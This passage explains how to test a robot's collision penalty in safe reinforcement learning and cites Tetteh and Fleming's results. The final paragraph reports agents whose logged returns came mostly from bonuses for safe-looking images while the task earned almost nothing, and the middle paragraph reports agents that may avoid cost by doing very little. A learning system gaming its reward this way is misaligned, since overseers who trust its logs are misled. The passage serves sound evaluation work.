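A robot that already takes the safe route at C = 10,000 will still take it at 100,000, so unchanged behaviour isn't evidence of a fault. The designer should also train with penalties below the break-even point, such as 200 and 1,000, to find where the robot switches routes, which should be near 2,000. Making collisions more common in the simulator would speed up the test, but it could hide problems caused by their rarity, such as forgetting.

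A fall in accidents is also not enough to show that a method works. In the hardest of Tetteh and Fleming's traffic settings, their method reduced the share of episodes with very high costs from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, so some drivers may have been less active. On a racing track, average cost rose almost in step with distance travelled, and no car completed a single stage of the route in 1,000 test episodes.

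Tetteh and Fleming also found that training logs can exaggerate success. One group of agents had a logged return of 31.8, which included bonuses for images that looked safe, but earned only 0.06 from the task itself. Two sets of runs with the same settings also differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in their rate of high-cost episodes. The designer should therefore repeat the test of C with several random seeds, and record deliveries and collisions separately, in their original units.
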